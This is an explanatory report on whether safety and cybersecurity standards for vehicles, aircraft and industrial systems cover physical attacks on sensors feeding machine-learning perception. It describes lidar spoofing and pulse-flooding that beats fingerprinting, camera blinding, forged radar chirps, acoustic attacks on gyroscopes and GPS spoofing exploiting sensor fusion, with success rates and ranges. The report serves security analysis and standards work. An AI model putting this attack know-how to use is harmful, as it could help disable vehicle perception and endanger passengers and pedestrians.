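# Do security standards for safety-critical machine learning cover attacks on sensors?

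## How sensor data reach a model, and how standards create obligations

A sensor-level attack deliberately manipulates what a sensor measures, the sensor's hardware, or its output before the data reach the software that acts on them. The attacker may use a laser, a loudspeaker or a radio transmitter, and does not need to break into a computer. Such attacks threaten cars, aircraft, drones and industrial machines because these products increasingly rely on perception, the part of a system that turns sensor data into a description of its surroundings. Perception now depends largely on machine learning models, which developers fit to large collections of examples instead of programming rule by rule.

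The same products must meet both safety and cybersecurity requirements, and sensors were a late addition to the cybersecurity requirements. NHTSA's *Cybersecurity Best Practices for the Safety of Modern Vehicles* (2022), guidance from the US vehicle safety regulator, describes the manipulation of sensor data as an emerging area and discusses it alongside "traditional" tampering with software and firmware. Whether a requirement covers an attack depends on where the attack enters the path from physical signal to action and on what kind of obligation the document creates.

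This section illustrates both points with a hypothetical driverless shuttle that carries passengers, some of them standing, around a hospital campus. Its emergency braking relies on a camera and a lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses.

### From a light pulse to the brakes

A pedestrian steps out 30 metres ahead of the shuttle. The lidar fires a pulse at time τ₀, the pulse bounces off the pedestrian, and the echo arrives at τ₁. Jin, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *PhantomLiDAR*, give the formula that turns this delay into a range R, with c as the speed of light:

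R = ½ · c · (τ₁ − τ₀)

Light takes about 200 nanoseconds to reach a pedestrian 30 metres away and return. The only evidence of the pedestrian's distance is that roughly the right kind of light arrived at that moment. If an attacker's matching pulse arrives after 100 nanoseconds instead, the formula gives a distance of 15 metres, where nobody is standing. Making a sensor report something false in this way is called spoofing. An attacker can also jam the sensor by overwhelming the echo with stray light, so that it reports nothing useful.

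The echo next strikes the sensing element, or transducer, which converts a physical quantity into an electrical signal. The lidar's transducer is a photodetector, and the camera's is an array of light-sensitive pixels. *SoK* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), whose title is short for "systematisation of knowledge", a label used by many surveys in security research, describes two ways in which a transducer responds to things it should ignore. The input may be of the right physical kind but too strong or at the wrong frequency. For example, a very bright light drives a pixel to its maximum, and the reading stays there however much brighter the light becomes. The input may also be of the wrong physical kind, as when sound at an accelerometer's resonant frequency shakes its moving parts and produces a reading of motion. Both are out-of-band signals, meaning that they lie outside what the designers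 meant the sensor to measure but still change its output.

The electrical signal is weak, so an analogue circuit amplifies and filters it. Wires in this circuit can act as unintended antennas for radio waves. The amplifier's output is also never exactly proportional to its input. Xiao and colleagues write the output as a₀ + a₁x + a₂x² + …, where x is the input. If the interference is a rapid oscillation A·sin(ωt), which averages to zero, the squared term produces a constant offset of a₂A²/2, which a filter that removes fast signals cannot remove.

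An analogue-to-digital converter then samples the voltage at fixed intervals. Interference at frequencies above half the sampling rate appears in the data at a lower frequency, an effect called aliasing. At 1,000 samples a second, for example, a 1,010-hertz tone appears as a 10-hertz wave that looks like any genuine slow change.

Firmware, the software inside the sensor, finds the echo in the digitised signal, computes the range and monitors the device for faults. According to Jin and colleagues, lidar makers commonly sort faults into two levels: a lesser fault puts the lidar into a warning state with reduced performance, and a more serious one can make it cut its own power or communication. This shutdown can prevent eye injuries, since a stalled motor could hold the laser on a single spot. But an attacker may be able to trigger it by disturbing a temperature monitor, without changing the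 light the lidar receives.

*SoK* (Kühr, Hamad and colleagues, 2024) traces these stages in a camera, from lens to application. Many cameras read out their pixels line by line, a method known as a rolling shutter, so light that flickers quickly leaves stripes across the picture. The camera corrects defective pixels and adjusts tones on the chip, then sends the image over a cable to a separate processor. Someone with access to that cable could substitute other images, and the survey includes one published attack of this sort. In preprocessing, an image signal processor reconstructs full colour, reduces the number of brightness levels and shrinks the picture to the size the application needs. Shrinking discards information, and researchers have crafted pictures that look harmless at full size but show something else when scaled down. The application also sends settings such as exposure back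 to the camera, so a burst of light in one frame may spoil the frames after it.

The model then receives its input, an image or a cloud of lidar points, and returns a list of objects with positions. In the shuttle, a fusion step combines the results from the two sensors, which gives partial protection against an attack on one of them. *SoK* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025), which traces how sensor errors travel through automated vehicles, treats fusion as a gate that a false lidar object passes only if the lidar dominates the combined result. Which attack the gate stops depends on the rule that the engineers chose. If the shuttle brakes when either sensor reports an obstacle, spoofing one sensor is enough to make it stop for nothing. Requiring both sensors to agree prevents this, but blinding one is then enough to keep the shuttle from stopping for the pedestrian.

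The last stage is control, which a sensor error does not always reach. Zhang and colleagues analyse a ghost vehicle that lidar spoofing creates in front of a car. A ghost very close to the bumper could cause hard braking directly, but attackers still find it hard to place one within 5 metres against modern lidars and robust detectors. Zhang and colleagues consider an indirect attack more feasible, in which the ghost appears at medium distance and moves. Tracking software joins the detections into one continuous object, filling in frames where the spoofing failed. Prediction software then extends the object's path until it crosses the car's, and the planner brakes to avoid the predicted collision. The shuttle would brake in the same way if it had the same modules, and its standing passengers would fall.

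### Sensor, scene and network

Most of the manipulations above are sensor-level attacks, and those that arrive as a physical signal, such as light, sound or radio waves, are physical-layer attacks. In a scene attack, somebody alters an object, for example by putting stickers on a sign, and the model misreads it even though the camera records it accurately.

Scene attacks and sensor-level attacks differ in whether the sensor records the scene faithfully, regardless of the tool used. *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (Gupta and Passerone, 2026) describes an experiment in which a mirror threw sunlight onto a 30 km/h sign and the classifier labelled it 80 km/h. The camera recorded what a bystander would have seen, so this is a scene attack. The paper also describes GhostStripe, which uses flickering light-emitting diodes and the camera's rolling shutter to put stripes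 into the image that people cannot see. Both attacks manipulate light, but GhostStripe is a sensor-level attack because it exploits the way the camera reads out its pixels.

Network attacks reach the data through software or a communication channel. A forged radio message that reports a flat tyre is a network attack because it does not involve the pressure sensor. A malicious update to the lidar's firmware is also a network attack. Splicing forged images into the camera cable by hand is a borderline case. It is a sensor-level attack because it changes the sensor's output before the output reaches the model, but the cable carries ordinary digital data, and ordinary digital protection works on it.

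Specialists do not all classify these attacks the same way. In *Taxonomy and Challenges of Out-of-Band Signal Injection Attacks and Defenses*, Giechaskiel and Rasmussen (2019) count shining infrared light into a camera as an out-of-band attack, but not shining visible light, because cameras are meant to record visible light. For similar reasons, they exclude relaying lidar pulses, overpowering GPS signals and heating a thermometer with a flame. Xiao and colleagues also exclude lidar spoofing, along with scene attacks. These choices are reasonable for a survey of hardware flaws, but a standard that borrowed such a definition would leave out false laser pulses, perhaps the most obvious threat to the shuttle.

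### What authentication proves

The standard remedy for forged data is cryptographic authentication. The sender computes a short tag from the data and a secret key, and the receiver uses a key to check that the tag matches the data. A match shows that the data came from a holder of the secret key and that nobody changed them afterwards. Authentication would stop the forged tyre message and the spliced camera images.

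An authentication tag would not stop the false laser pulse. If the pulse makes the lidar measure 15 metres, the lidar computes a valid tag for that reading and sends both, and every check succeeds. *Sensor Security (2022)* locates the problem at the sensor's input, where analogue signals from the environment are not encrypted, so a genuine signal and a counterfeit of the same shape produce the same output. Giechaskiel and Rasmussen conclude that neither the measurement itself nor the analogue part of the connection behind it can be authenticated.

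Moving the cryptography closer to the sensing element narrows the gap but does not close it. *Fingerprinting Analog IoT Sensors for Secret-Free Authentication (2020)* addresses the unprotected wire between an analogue sensor and the chip that processes its signal, a problem that researchers call sensor-crypto separation. The proposed method applies alternating currents to the sensor and identifies it by its electrical response. This can reveal a swapped sensor, but an authentic sensor can still give a false reading. Putting the sensing element, converter and processor into one sealed chip does not prevent this either. Giechaskiel and Rasmussen point out that sound has caused false readings in accelerometers and gyroscopes built this way.

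The remaining option is to test the physical signal itself. A lidar is an active sensor, meaning that it emits the signal whose echo it measures, so it can vary its pulses unpredictably and reject echoes that do not match. *Attack Resilience and Recovery using Physical Challenge Response Authentication for Active Sensors (2016)* develops this idea of a physical challenge and response. The shuttle's camera cannot use this method because it emits no signal, so the plausibility of its data has to be checked against another source, such as the lidar or a map.

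### Documents and their force

Laws and standards bind manufacturers to different degrees. Anyone covered by a regulation must comply or face legal consequences. In Europe and many other countries, regulations for road vehicles take effect through type approval. Before selling a type of vehicle, the manufacturer needs a certificate from an authority that it meets the regulations. UN Regulation 155 makes cybersecurity part of type approval.

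A standard has no force of its own. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 1025/2012* (2012) defines it as a technical specification from a recognised standardisation body "with which compliance is not compulsory". It gains force when a law refers to it, a customer writes it into a contract, or an authority accepts it as evidence. Under European law, the European Commission can request a standard to support particular legislation, and the result is called a harmonised standard. If the standard satisfies the legal requirements it aims to cover, the Commission publishes a reference to it, and products that follow it are then presumed to meet those requirements. Products may also meet the requirements in other ways.

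What a standard regulates matters as much as its legal weight. *ISO/SAE21434 Road Vehicles* (2021), published jointly by SAE International and the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), is the main cybersecurity standard for cars. It is a process standard, which means it sets requirements for how a company organises cybersecurity and manages risk. According to its scope statement, it "does not prescribe specific technology or solutions". Under such a standard, the shuttle's maker has to look for threats, rate them and justify its decisions, but two makers can comply while reaching opposite conclusions about the threat from lasers. A product requirement would leave less room for such differences. An example might be that the shuttle must stop for a dummy at 30 metres while a laser of stated power shines at its lidar.

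The phrase "technical specification" has two meanings. In the European regulation it means any document that lays down technical requirements for a product, process, service or system, so every standard is one. ISO uses it for a provisional document, published while the subject is still developing or the experts cannot yet agree on a full International Standard. ISO also issues Publicly Available Specifications, which meet urgent needs and last at most six years, and Technical Reports, which give information but set no requirements. Even in a full standard, not every sentence is a requirement. By convention "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation, and an annex marked "informative" creates no obligations.

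Guidance makes the weakest claim on a manufacturer. NHTSA calls its own document "non-binding and voluntary", and its recommendations say "should" throughout.

This is also hard to check, because ISO and SAE sell most of their standards and often publish little more than the scope and a few definitions for free. Outsiders therefore know many clauses only from regulators and researchers who quote them.

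### Four strengths of coverage

To say that a document covers an attack can mean at least four things, in rising order of strength:

1. The document does not exclude the attack. The published scope of ISO/SAE 21434 takes in the electrical and electronic systems of series-production road vehicles, with their components and interfaces. A shuttle's lidar fits that description, but the scope does not mention lasers.
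2. The document names the attack, so that a manufacturer can hardly claim to have overlooked it.
3. The document requires a countermeasure, for instance a check of each lidar obstacle against the camera. A weak check might still comply.
4. The document requires a test with a specified attack signal and a criterion for passing. Only here does someone have to show that the shuttle still brakes when it should.

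A document's level on this scale is independent of its legal force. NHTSA's guidance reaches the second level because it lists jamming and spoofing of lidar and radar, camera blinding, GPS spoofing and altered road signs. But NHTSA asks manufacturers only to "consider" these risks, so a shuttle maker that ignored the list would break no rule. A binding regulation, by contrast, may reach only the first level.

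A document can also be at different levels for different attacks. For example, a rule that every sensor must authenticate its messages requires a countermeasure against forged data on the camera cable, but not against a laser pointed at the lidar or a sticker on a sign.

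## What sensor attacks have achieved in experiments

Researchers have successfully attacked lidars, cameras, radars, ultrasonic sensors and motion sensors. Most of their experiments produced a false reading in a laboratory or a wrong result from a detection model. Only a few show a whole vehicle braking, stopping or crashing, and the best documented of these involve lidar.

### False and missing lidar echoes

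Placing a false lidar point requires precise timing, since an error of 10 nanoseconds moves it by 1.5 metres. The attacker also needs to know where the lidar is pointing, which was easy to predict when lidars scanned in a fixed pattern. Many newer models vary the timing of their pulses at random, so an attacker can no longer reliably place false points in their scans.

Driving software may not detect an object even when false points are well placed. In *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2019), researchers replayed recorded false points to Apollo, the open-source driving software of the Chinese company Baidu. They also tried points in different shapes, but Apollo reported no obstacle in any of these trials. A real car 7 metres ahead returned many more points, over a much wider angle, than the researchers' laser could produce. When the researchers designed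 the points to exploit weaknesses in Apollo's detection model, Apollo did report false obstacles. Zhang and colleagues note that attacks designed this way may need only a few synthetic points.

Hiding a real object requires less precise timing. The attacker sends pulses at the lidar much faster than the lidar emits its own, so nearly every measurement picks up a false return. According to *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation* (2026), the output becomes almost random noise. Randomising the lidar's pulse timing does not prevent the attack, because the attacker does not need to predict the pulses. Researchers usually class this as spoofing, although its effect is closer to jamming.

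Some newer lidars also use pulse fingerprinting. They send pulses in pairs, vary the gap within each pair and reject echoes with a different gap. Manufacturers introduced this to keep lidars from interfering with one another, but it also hinders attackers. If an attacker sends pulses fast enough, some will still match the gap by chance. More complicated pulse patterns would be harder to match, but they would need more laser power, which eye safety limits.

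*On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle* (Sato, Suzuki et al., 2025) reports tests of lidar spoofing attacks on a moving car. In earlier experiments, targets had moved at no more than 5 km/h and attackers had been at most 15 metres away. The new device located the lidar by the infrared light it emits and could aim at it from 110 metres.

On a private road, a person drove a car with a lidar on its roof towards a pedestrian, who stood 2 metres to the side of the lane for safety. The team made four runs at each of six speeds, up to 60 km/h. They also attacked a self-driving test vehicle controlled by Autoware, another open-source driving system.

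| Attack | Lidar | Driver and speed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hide a pedestrian | Livox Horizon | Human, 60 km/h | 100% success at 30–70 m from the pedestrian, 96% at 20–30 m |
| Hide a pedestrian | Hesai AT128, with fingerprinting | Human, 60 km/h | 100% success at 40–70 m, 87% at 30–40 m, 50% at 20–30 m |
| Create a wall | Velodyne VLP-32c, with a fixed scan pattern | Human, 60 km/h | About 1,000 false points at 20–30 m from the wall |
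| Hide an inflatable car | Velodyne VLP-32c | Autoware, up to 5 km/h | The vehicle hit the inflatable car |
| Create a wall | Velodyne VLP-32c | Autoware, 15 km/h | The vehicle stopped and did not move again during the attack |

The Livox result is the most worrying for a fast vehicle. A car at 60 km/h takes three seconds to go from 70 metres to 20 metres away from a pedestrian. Sato and colleagues use 20 metres as the braking distance, with no allowance for reaction time. If the pedestrian stays hidden for those three seconds, the car cannot stop in time.

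In the Hesai test, the detector found the pedestrian in only 49% of measurements at 20–30 metres even without an attack, so a 50% success rate there doesn't show that the attack had any effect. The clearest evidence comes from 50–70 metres, where the detector found the pedestrian in every measurement without the attack and in none with it. In stationary tests, the same method removed all of the AT128's points within the targeted angle and 96% of those from another lidar that uses fingerprinting.

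The collision with the inflatable car shows that a lidar attack can make a vehicle crash. Without the attack, the same vehicle stopped 7 metres short. But the researchers kept the vehicle to walking pace to avoid damage, and its lidar was an older type. Its software found obstacles by grouping neighbouring points, a geometric method that involves no machine learning. The tests with the human driver used learned detectors, but the detectors' output did not control the car. No test combined a newer lidar, a learned detector, road speed and automated driving.

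An attacker can also bypass the lidar's optics. Jin and colleagues directed radio waves at five commercial lidars, and the effect depended on which internal part picked them up:

- In the receiving circuit, interference shifted measured distances by up to 10 centimetres. A suitably modulated signal created more than 16,000 false points in one model, where lasers had produced fewer than 3,000.
- In the receiving circuit or the monitoring sensors, it displaced or erased points. This hid an object from a detector at an attack distance of 5 metres.
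- In the part that steers the beam, it made two models shut down, and they stayed off until someone restarted them.

Radio waves need less careful aiming than a laser, but they have a shorter range. Five metres is a long range for a radio attack, since many of those that Xiao and colleagues surveyed worked only within 10 centimetres. An attack that shuts down the lidar is also easier to handle than one that hides a pedestrian, because a vehicle can detect the loss of lidar data and stop.

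Vehicles often also use lidar to work out where they are, by matching the current scan with a map or with earlier scans. False points can spoil the match. *SLAMSpoof* (2025) considers a roadside attacker and a robot on a fixed route, such as an automated bus. The hospital shuttle would fit that description. The attack assumes that the robot finds its position by lidar alone. Earlier attacks of this kind often failed in city streets and indoors, where a scan contains many distinctive features. *D-SLAMSpoof* (Nagata, Koide and colleagues, 2026) raised the success rate in such places by changing the false points over time to mislead the matching software.

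The simplest equipment used in these attacks is a mirror. A lidar locates points on the assumption that its light travels in a straight line, so a beam deflected by a mirror produces a point in the wrong place or no point at all. In *Seeing is Deceiving*, Yahia, Alla and colleagues (2025) used mirrors to make objects appear and disappear in lidar data, and examined the consequences for a vehicle in CARLA, a driving simulator. This attack is on the border between sensor-level and scene attacks, because the lidar times the light correctly and only the assumption about its path is wrong.

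### Cameras, radar and ultrasonic sensors

For sensors other than lidar, Xiao and colleagues offer a way to compare very different attacks. They divide physical signals into seven kinds, including sound, light, heat and magnetism, and trace how the attacker's signal is converted, step by step, into a voltage inside the sensor. For example, a laser can inject spoken commands into a microphone because the light heats the membrane, the heat moves it and the movement produces a voltage. They call an out-of-band signal "out-of-range" if it is the physical kind the sensor is designed to measure, and "cross-field" if it is another kind. They then rate each published attack by its range, the cost and size of the equipment, and how much the attacker must know about the sensor.

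Blinding an optical sensor such as a camera scores well on all four ratings. It works from more than 10 metres away and requires no special knowledge of the sensor. In some experiments it took only a hand-held device that cost less than $100. However, keeping the beam on a distant sensor usually requires a fixed mount, which makes the attack somewhat less convenient.

It is harder to make a camera register something specific. Zhang and colleagues survey experiments in which lasers made software misread traffic lights, infrared light created false detections, and strong light disrupted distance estimates. These attacks are all difficult to aim. They also work less well on nearby objects, the ones that call for immediate braking, because these fill more of the picture and show more detail.

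Sound can also affect a camera through the motion sensors that stabilise its picture. It causes false motion readings, which make the stabiliser move the lens unnecessarily and blur the image. In one experiment that Zhang and colleagues describe, researchers combined this blur with a printed pattern. The pattern alone did not affect the detector, but it failed when they added the sound. Checking the scene or testing the camera separately might not reveal such an attack.

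Car radars commonly transmit a radio wave whose frequency rises steadily, a sweep known as a chirp. By the time an echo returns, the radar is already transmitting at a higher frequency. The difference between the two frequencies, Δf, gives the range, where S is the rate at which the frequency rises:

R = c · Δf / (2S)

If the frequency rises by 30 megahertz every microsecond, a difference of 2 megahertz means the object is 10 metres away. A forged chirp with a different offset makes a false object appear at another distance. Zhang and colleagues list experiments in which attackers created false objects this way, moved them, changed their apparent direction or drowned out the real echoes.

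Some of these attackers knew the radar's settings beforehand, and others worked them out from its transmissions. The attacker's signal weakens with distance, and hiding an object takes enough power to saturate the receiver. In the analysis by Zhang and colleagues, a false radar object causes braking or a lane change only if the vehicle relies on radar alone to detect objects. The most likely targets are therefore functions that often depend on radar, such as automatic emergency braking and blind-spot detection.

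Ultrasonic parking sensors measure distance by timing echoes, as lidar does, but they use sound, which is nearly a million times slower than light. The echo from an obstacle 2 metres away takes about 12 milliseconds. A timing error of one microsecond would move a lidar point by 150 metres but change an ultrasonic reading by less than a fifth of a millimetre. Spoofing an ultrasonic sensor therefore doesn't require the precise timing that spoofing a lidar does, and an attacker can jam the sensor by emitting ultrasound. Yan, Xu and Liu presented contactless attacks on radar and ultrasonic sensors at the DEF CON hacker conference in 2016. Because ultrasonic sensors are mainly used for parking and other slow manoeuvres, a successful attack on one is likely to do less damage than an attack on a lidar or radar.

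### Sound against motion sensors

Attackers can use sound to make an accelerometer or gyroscope resonate, but only from a limited distance. The longest range Xiao and colleagues found for an acoustic attack on a sensor not meant to detect sound is 7.7 metres. The attacker has to know the resonant frequency and usually needs a bulky audio amplifier. Zhang and colleagues add that the sensor's mounting, damping by nearby materials and background noise can all weaken the effect.

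A false reading does not always disturb the vehicle. Drones correct their attitude many times a second, and according to Xiao and colleagues their control systems ignore most oscillations faster than about 5 hertz. The 10-hertz wave in the earlier example of aliasing would probably do little harm. Slow or constant errors are much more dangerous because the software adds them up over time. A constant acceleration error of only 0.1 m/s² grows into a position error of 5 metres after 10 seconds, if nothing corrects it:

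½ × 0.1 × 10² = 5

Feedback can also destabilise the system. When a stabiliser corrects a movement that never happened, it creates a real one. The sensor's next reading then mixes the real movement with the false one, and the device may start to shake.

### From a false reading to an accident

Xiao and colleagues explain how a signal gets into a sensor. Zhang and colleagues trace how the resulting error affects the vehicle's movement. They reviewed 121 papers and drew a graph for each attack. Each graph starts with the attacker's signal, continues through errors in components such as detection or tracking, and ends in a physical event such as a collision. At each step, the error must meet a condition to reach the next.

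How far an error spreads through the system also depends on its precision, meaning how closely the attacker controls it, and its continuity, meaning whether it lasts from one frame of sensor data to the next. Zhang and colleagues rate continuity as medium at best if an attack succeeds in fewer than 90% of frames. Hiding an object requires high continuity, because tracking software keeps track of an object through a few missed detections. The attack on the Livox lidar met the 90% threshold at every distance down to 20 metres, while the attack on the Hesai lidar fell just short at 30–40 metres, with a success rate of 87%.

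Attacks that create false objects are less demanding, because tracking software fills in frames where the object is missing. Sato and colleagues also point out that a false wall may cause hard braking even if it appears for only a few frames.

Zhang and colleagues used the graphs to find 12 attacks that other researchers had largely overlooked, and tested three of them on recorded driving data. In one test, they changed the label of a nearby car to "motorcycle" for half a second. Although the car remained in the sensor data throughout, the tracker dropped it and started a new object, which had too little history for the software to predict the car's path. The researchers altered the data directly, so the test does not show that an attacker could produce the same error on a road.

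Fifteen security researchers assessed the graphs for papers they had written or knew well. At least 90% of them rated the graphs correct or largely correct on each point, but only 53% approved of how the graphs handle uncertainty. The method also assumes separate modules for detection, tracking, prediction and planning, so it leaves out systems in which a single model turns sensor data directly into driving commands.

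### What combining sensors stops

An object that disappears from the lidar data may still be visible to the camera. Zhang and colleagues conclude that combining sensors makes attacks on a single sensor considerably harder. But of the 59 attacks on object detection or localisation in their survey, researchers had tested only 4 against a system that combines sensors. Most published success rates are therefore weak evidence of how well the attacks would work on vehicles that combine sensors.

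Nagata and colleagues tested a defence that compares the vehicle's position according to the lidar with an estimate from the motion sensors, which adds up the vehicle's movements since its last known position. If the lidar position suddenly changes and the motion sensors have measured no matching movement, something is wrong. The defence detected the lidar attacks, including the team's own improved one, and greatly reduced the resulting drift.

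Several sensors of the same type can also help if they have different weaknesses. Some drone controllers contain motion sensors with different resonant frequencies, so a tone that disturbs one is unlikely to disturb the others. Two identical lidars offer less protection. Sato and colleagues observe that lidars interfere with each other when they scan the same area, so a vehicle with several usually assigns each area to only one. An attacker who blinds that lidar hides the area, and could use additional devices to attack the other lidars.

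Attackers can also exploit the way a system combines camera and lidar data. A camera measures direction well but distance poorly. Everything in line with a parked car, as seen from the camera, lies within a widening wedge of space called a frustum. In the frustum attack by Hallyburton and colleagues, which Gupta and Passerone describe, the false lidar points lie within this wedge. The camera detects a car in that direction, and the lidar gives the wrong distance. Hallyburton and colleagues tested the attack on five models that combined camera and lidar data at different stages, and on systems that used lidar alone. Checking that the two sensors' data match cannot catch this attack, because the data match on direction and the camera measures distance too poorly to reveal the error.

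Localisation systems have a related weakness, because they give more weight to sensors with smaller expected errors. A simple system weights each position estimate by 1/σ², where σ is the estimate's expected error. If that error is 1 metre for GPS and 0.1 metres for lidar, GPS receives about 1% of the weight, and a false GPS position 10 metres away moves the combined estimate by only 10 centimetres. On a featureless road, the expected lidar error might rise to 2 metres. GPS would then receive 80% of the weight, and the same false position would move the estimate by 8 metres.

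Shen and colleagues exploited this effect in an experiment that both surveys discuss. They spoofed GPS when the lidar and motion sensor readings were uncertain, and the combined position estimate drifted far enough to take the vehicle off the road. Nashimoto and colleagues found a similar weakness in systems that combine a gyroscope, an accelerometer and a magnetometer to estimate tilt. One sensor dominated the result, so spoofing that sensor alone was enough to falsify the tilt estimate.

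Systems that combine sensors also depend on the data arriving at the same time. Zhang and colleagues tested this on BEVFusion, a widely used model that combines camera and lidar data. When they delayed the lidar data by one second, the model missed a vehicle 10 metres ahead. Earlier attacks had slowed detection by more than 8 seconds in some cases, although a vehicle that checks the age of its data could reject such late results.

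Redundancy also fails when sensors share a power supply. Xiao and colleagues point out that interference in a common cable can reach every sensor on it, so adding more sensors of any type would not help.

### How practical the attacks are

Newer equipment has made it easier to aim at sensors on moving vehicles. *Anywhere, Any-Stymie* (2026) lists precise aiming, tight timing and continuous contact with the sensor as requirements that are hard to sustain against a moving vehicle, which was a fair description of earlier equipment. In tests by Sato and colleagues, software that searched ordinary camera images for the lidar found it at 5 metres but never at 10. Their infrared method removed much of the difficulty, and success rates did not fall as the car went faster. Tight timing matters much less for hiding real objects than for placing false ones.

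The researchers' system tracked the lidar only from side to side, which was enough because the road was flat and straight and they knew the lidar's height. They describe the equipment as costly. These limits rule out a casual attacker at a random bend, but a determined attacker could choose a suitable stretch of road and find out which lidar a robotaxi carries.

A more serious objection is that researchers often connect a detector, a tracker and a predictor and treat the result as a self-driving car. Zhang and colleagues show why this can exaggerate an attack's effect. Apollo, for example, smooths the paths of objects before predicting their movement and may make no prediction for an object that hardly moves. One published attack depended on a false prediction about a parked car, and Apollo would not have made that prediction. Many published attacks also assume that the attacker knows the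 detection model in detail, which is unrealistic for a stranger at the roadside.

Newer research does not fully answer this objection. *ATLAS* (2026), a benchmark for lidar perception, simulates a roadside attacker who adds or removes points, and cites earlier physical experiments to justify how many. Such a benchmark can measure how a model responds to corrupted data, but not how often an attacker would succeed in corrupting a passing car's data. The Autoware collision is better evidence on that point, despite the low speed and simple detector.

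Industry may also be better prepared than the experiments suggest. In *Securing (Vision-Based) Autonomous Systems*, Lopez Pellicer, Angelov and Suri (2025) describe industry practice against GPS, radar and lidar attacks as relatively mature and consider attacks on vision models a greater danger. They say this to explain why their survey concentrates on vision, and they do not test it. The lidar experiments support it only in part. Randomizing the timing of a lidar's pulses prevents attackers from placing false objects precisely, but flooding the sensor with pulses at a higher rate got past fingerprinting in three commercial lidars. Sato and colleagues acknowledge that robotaxi companies may have private countermeasures, but outsiders cannot check how good these are.

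Hiding objects with a flood of pulses leaves a strange random pattern in the lidar data, and Sato and colleagues expect that software could recognise it without much difficulty. A car that recognised the attack 70 metres from the pedestrian and braked at once would stop with about 50 metres to spare. But recognising the attack does not recover the hidden objects. *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation* argues that the lidar's output points contain too little information to restore the scene, and proposes using the full light signal from which the lidar extracted them. Until such methods are ready, the safe response is to slow down or stop, which still allows an attacker to halt traffic.

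It is also unclear whether anyone would attempt these attacks outside experiments. None of the studies discussed here documents a malicious attack on a vehicle's perception sensors in ordinary traffic, whereas aircraft regularly encounter deliberate GNSS interference. Someone who wants to cause a crash also has simpler methods, such as throwing a rock. Sato and colleagues respond that a lidar attack targets the automated driving itself, so it might appeal to someone who wants to discredit the technology or a company that sells it.

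The lack of known cases is only partly reassuring, because an attack could be mistaken for an accident. Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *From bits to atoms* that a hostile laser pulse and a chance reflection can cause the same perception failure. Unless a vehicle stores its raw sensor data, investigators may be unable to tell which one occurred.

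## Definitions that leave physical attacks out: aviation and industrial control

Attacks on aircraft sensors happen outside the laboratory. In 2022, somebody transmitted false satellite navigation signals around Dallas airport. Pilots had to switch to ground-based navigation and radar guidance, and more than 230 departures were delayed. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, describes the incident in *Air Travel Communications Threatened by Spoofing and Jamming Concerns* (2026). It is unclear whether aviation's main cybersecurity rules cover this kind of spoofing, and they expressly exclude jamming.

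These rules leave out physical attacks because of a definition. Under the rules, a manufacturer lists the possible attacks, rates the risk of each and reduces the risks that are too high. The manufacturer does not list attacks that fall outside the definition, however likely or dangerous they are.

In industrial control, many sensors cannot meet the main security standard for components, and a sensor that met it could still report a false measurement.

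### What counts as an attack on an aircraft

Aviation cybersecurity rules address attacks that regulators call "intentional unauthorised electronic interactions", or IUEI. In a proposed rule, *Equipment, Systems, and Network Information Security Protection* (2024), the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) defines an IUEI as a circumstance or event that could affect the aircraft because of human action. The action must involve "unauthorized access, use, disclosure, denial, disruption, modification, or destruction" of information or of the aircraft's system interfaces. The definition includes malware and the effects of external systems.

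The name itself limits what the definition covers. "Intentional" excludes accidents such as one near Newark Airport in 2012, when, according to GAO, a passing truck driver unintentionally interfered with the airport's GPS. "Electronic" fits malware but is harder to apply to a loudspeaker that shakes a drone's gyroscope, because the attacker's signal is sound and becomes electrical only inside the sensor.

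Jamming would otherwise meet the definition, since it is deliberate and denies information to a receiver, so the FAA excludes it separately. The FAA states in a footnote that IUEI "does not include physical attacks such as electromagnetic jamming", and later in the same document that the definition "does not include physical attacks or electromagnetic jamming".

The difference affects whether the exclusion covers other sensor-level attacks. "Such as" makes jamming an example of a physical attack, and if radio waves from a distant transmitter count, laser light and sound presumably do too. "Or" makes jamming a separate exclusion, so "physical attacks" could mean only hands-on tampering. Another footnote supports this narrower meaning, because its examples of physical security problems that the FAA's aircraft cybersecurity work leaves out all require access to the aircraft: improper maintenance,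 fuel contamination and the cutting of wire bundles.

The FAA's text settles the first three rows of this table. The rest are inferences from the two wordings.

| Attack | "Physical attacks such as electromagnetic jamming" | "Physical attacks or electromagnetic jamming" |
|---|---|---|
| Malware from a maintenance laptop | Covered | Covered |
| Cutting a sensor's wires | Excluded | Excluded |
| Jamming a GPS receiver | Excluded | Excluded |
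| Spoofing a GPS receiver | Probably excluded | Probably covered |
| Shining a laser into a camera | Probably excluded | Unclear |
| Directing sound at a gyroscope | Probably excluded | Unclear, because sound is not electronic |

The FAA takes the "such as" wording from a glossary by RTCA, a US organisation that develops technical aviation standards. GAO's July 2026 audit, *Aviation Cybersecurity*, repeats it almost word for word. The proposed regulation uses the term without defining it, so a manufacturer has to look for the exclusion in the FAA's explanation or in the glossary.

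According to the FAA, other federal agencies deal with people who damage an aircraft after gaining physical access to it. The FAA does not name these agencies, and its examples do not include someone outside the airport fence with a transmitter. One of the agencies may be the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which co-leads aviation security with the FAA. But GAO found that the TSA's cybersecurity plan dates from 2018 and does not define the agency's role in overseeing the security programmes of airports and aircraft operators.

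### How the definition reaches manufacturers

The central standard for aircraft cybersecurity is RTCA's DO-326A, which EUROCAE, RTCA's European counterpart, publishes as ED-202A. Both versions date from 2014. It is a process standard, like ISO/SAE 21434 for cars. Companion documents cover methods and the protection of aircraft already in service.

In Europe, the standard gains its force from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA). EASA's *AMC-20 Amendment 18* (2020) introduced AMC 20-42, an "acceptable means of compliance", which is a method that EASA accepts in advance as meeting its rules. Manufacturers may use another method if EASA agrees. AMC 20-42 accepts the process in ED-202A, which runs roughly as follows:

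1. Describe the security environment, including assumptions about outside organisations.
2. Identify the assets that need protection.
3. Identify the paths by which an attacker could reach them.
4. Assess what a successful attack would do to safety.
5. Evaluate the level of threat, taking existing protection into account.
6. Decide whether the risk is acceptable. If not, add protection and repeat the assessment.

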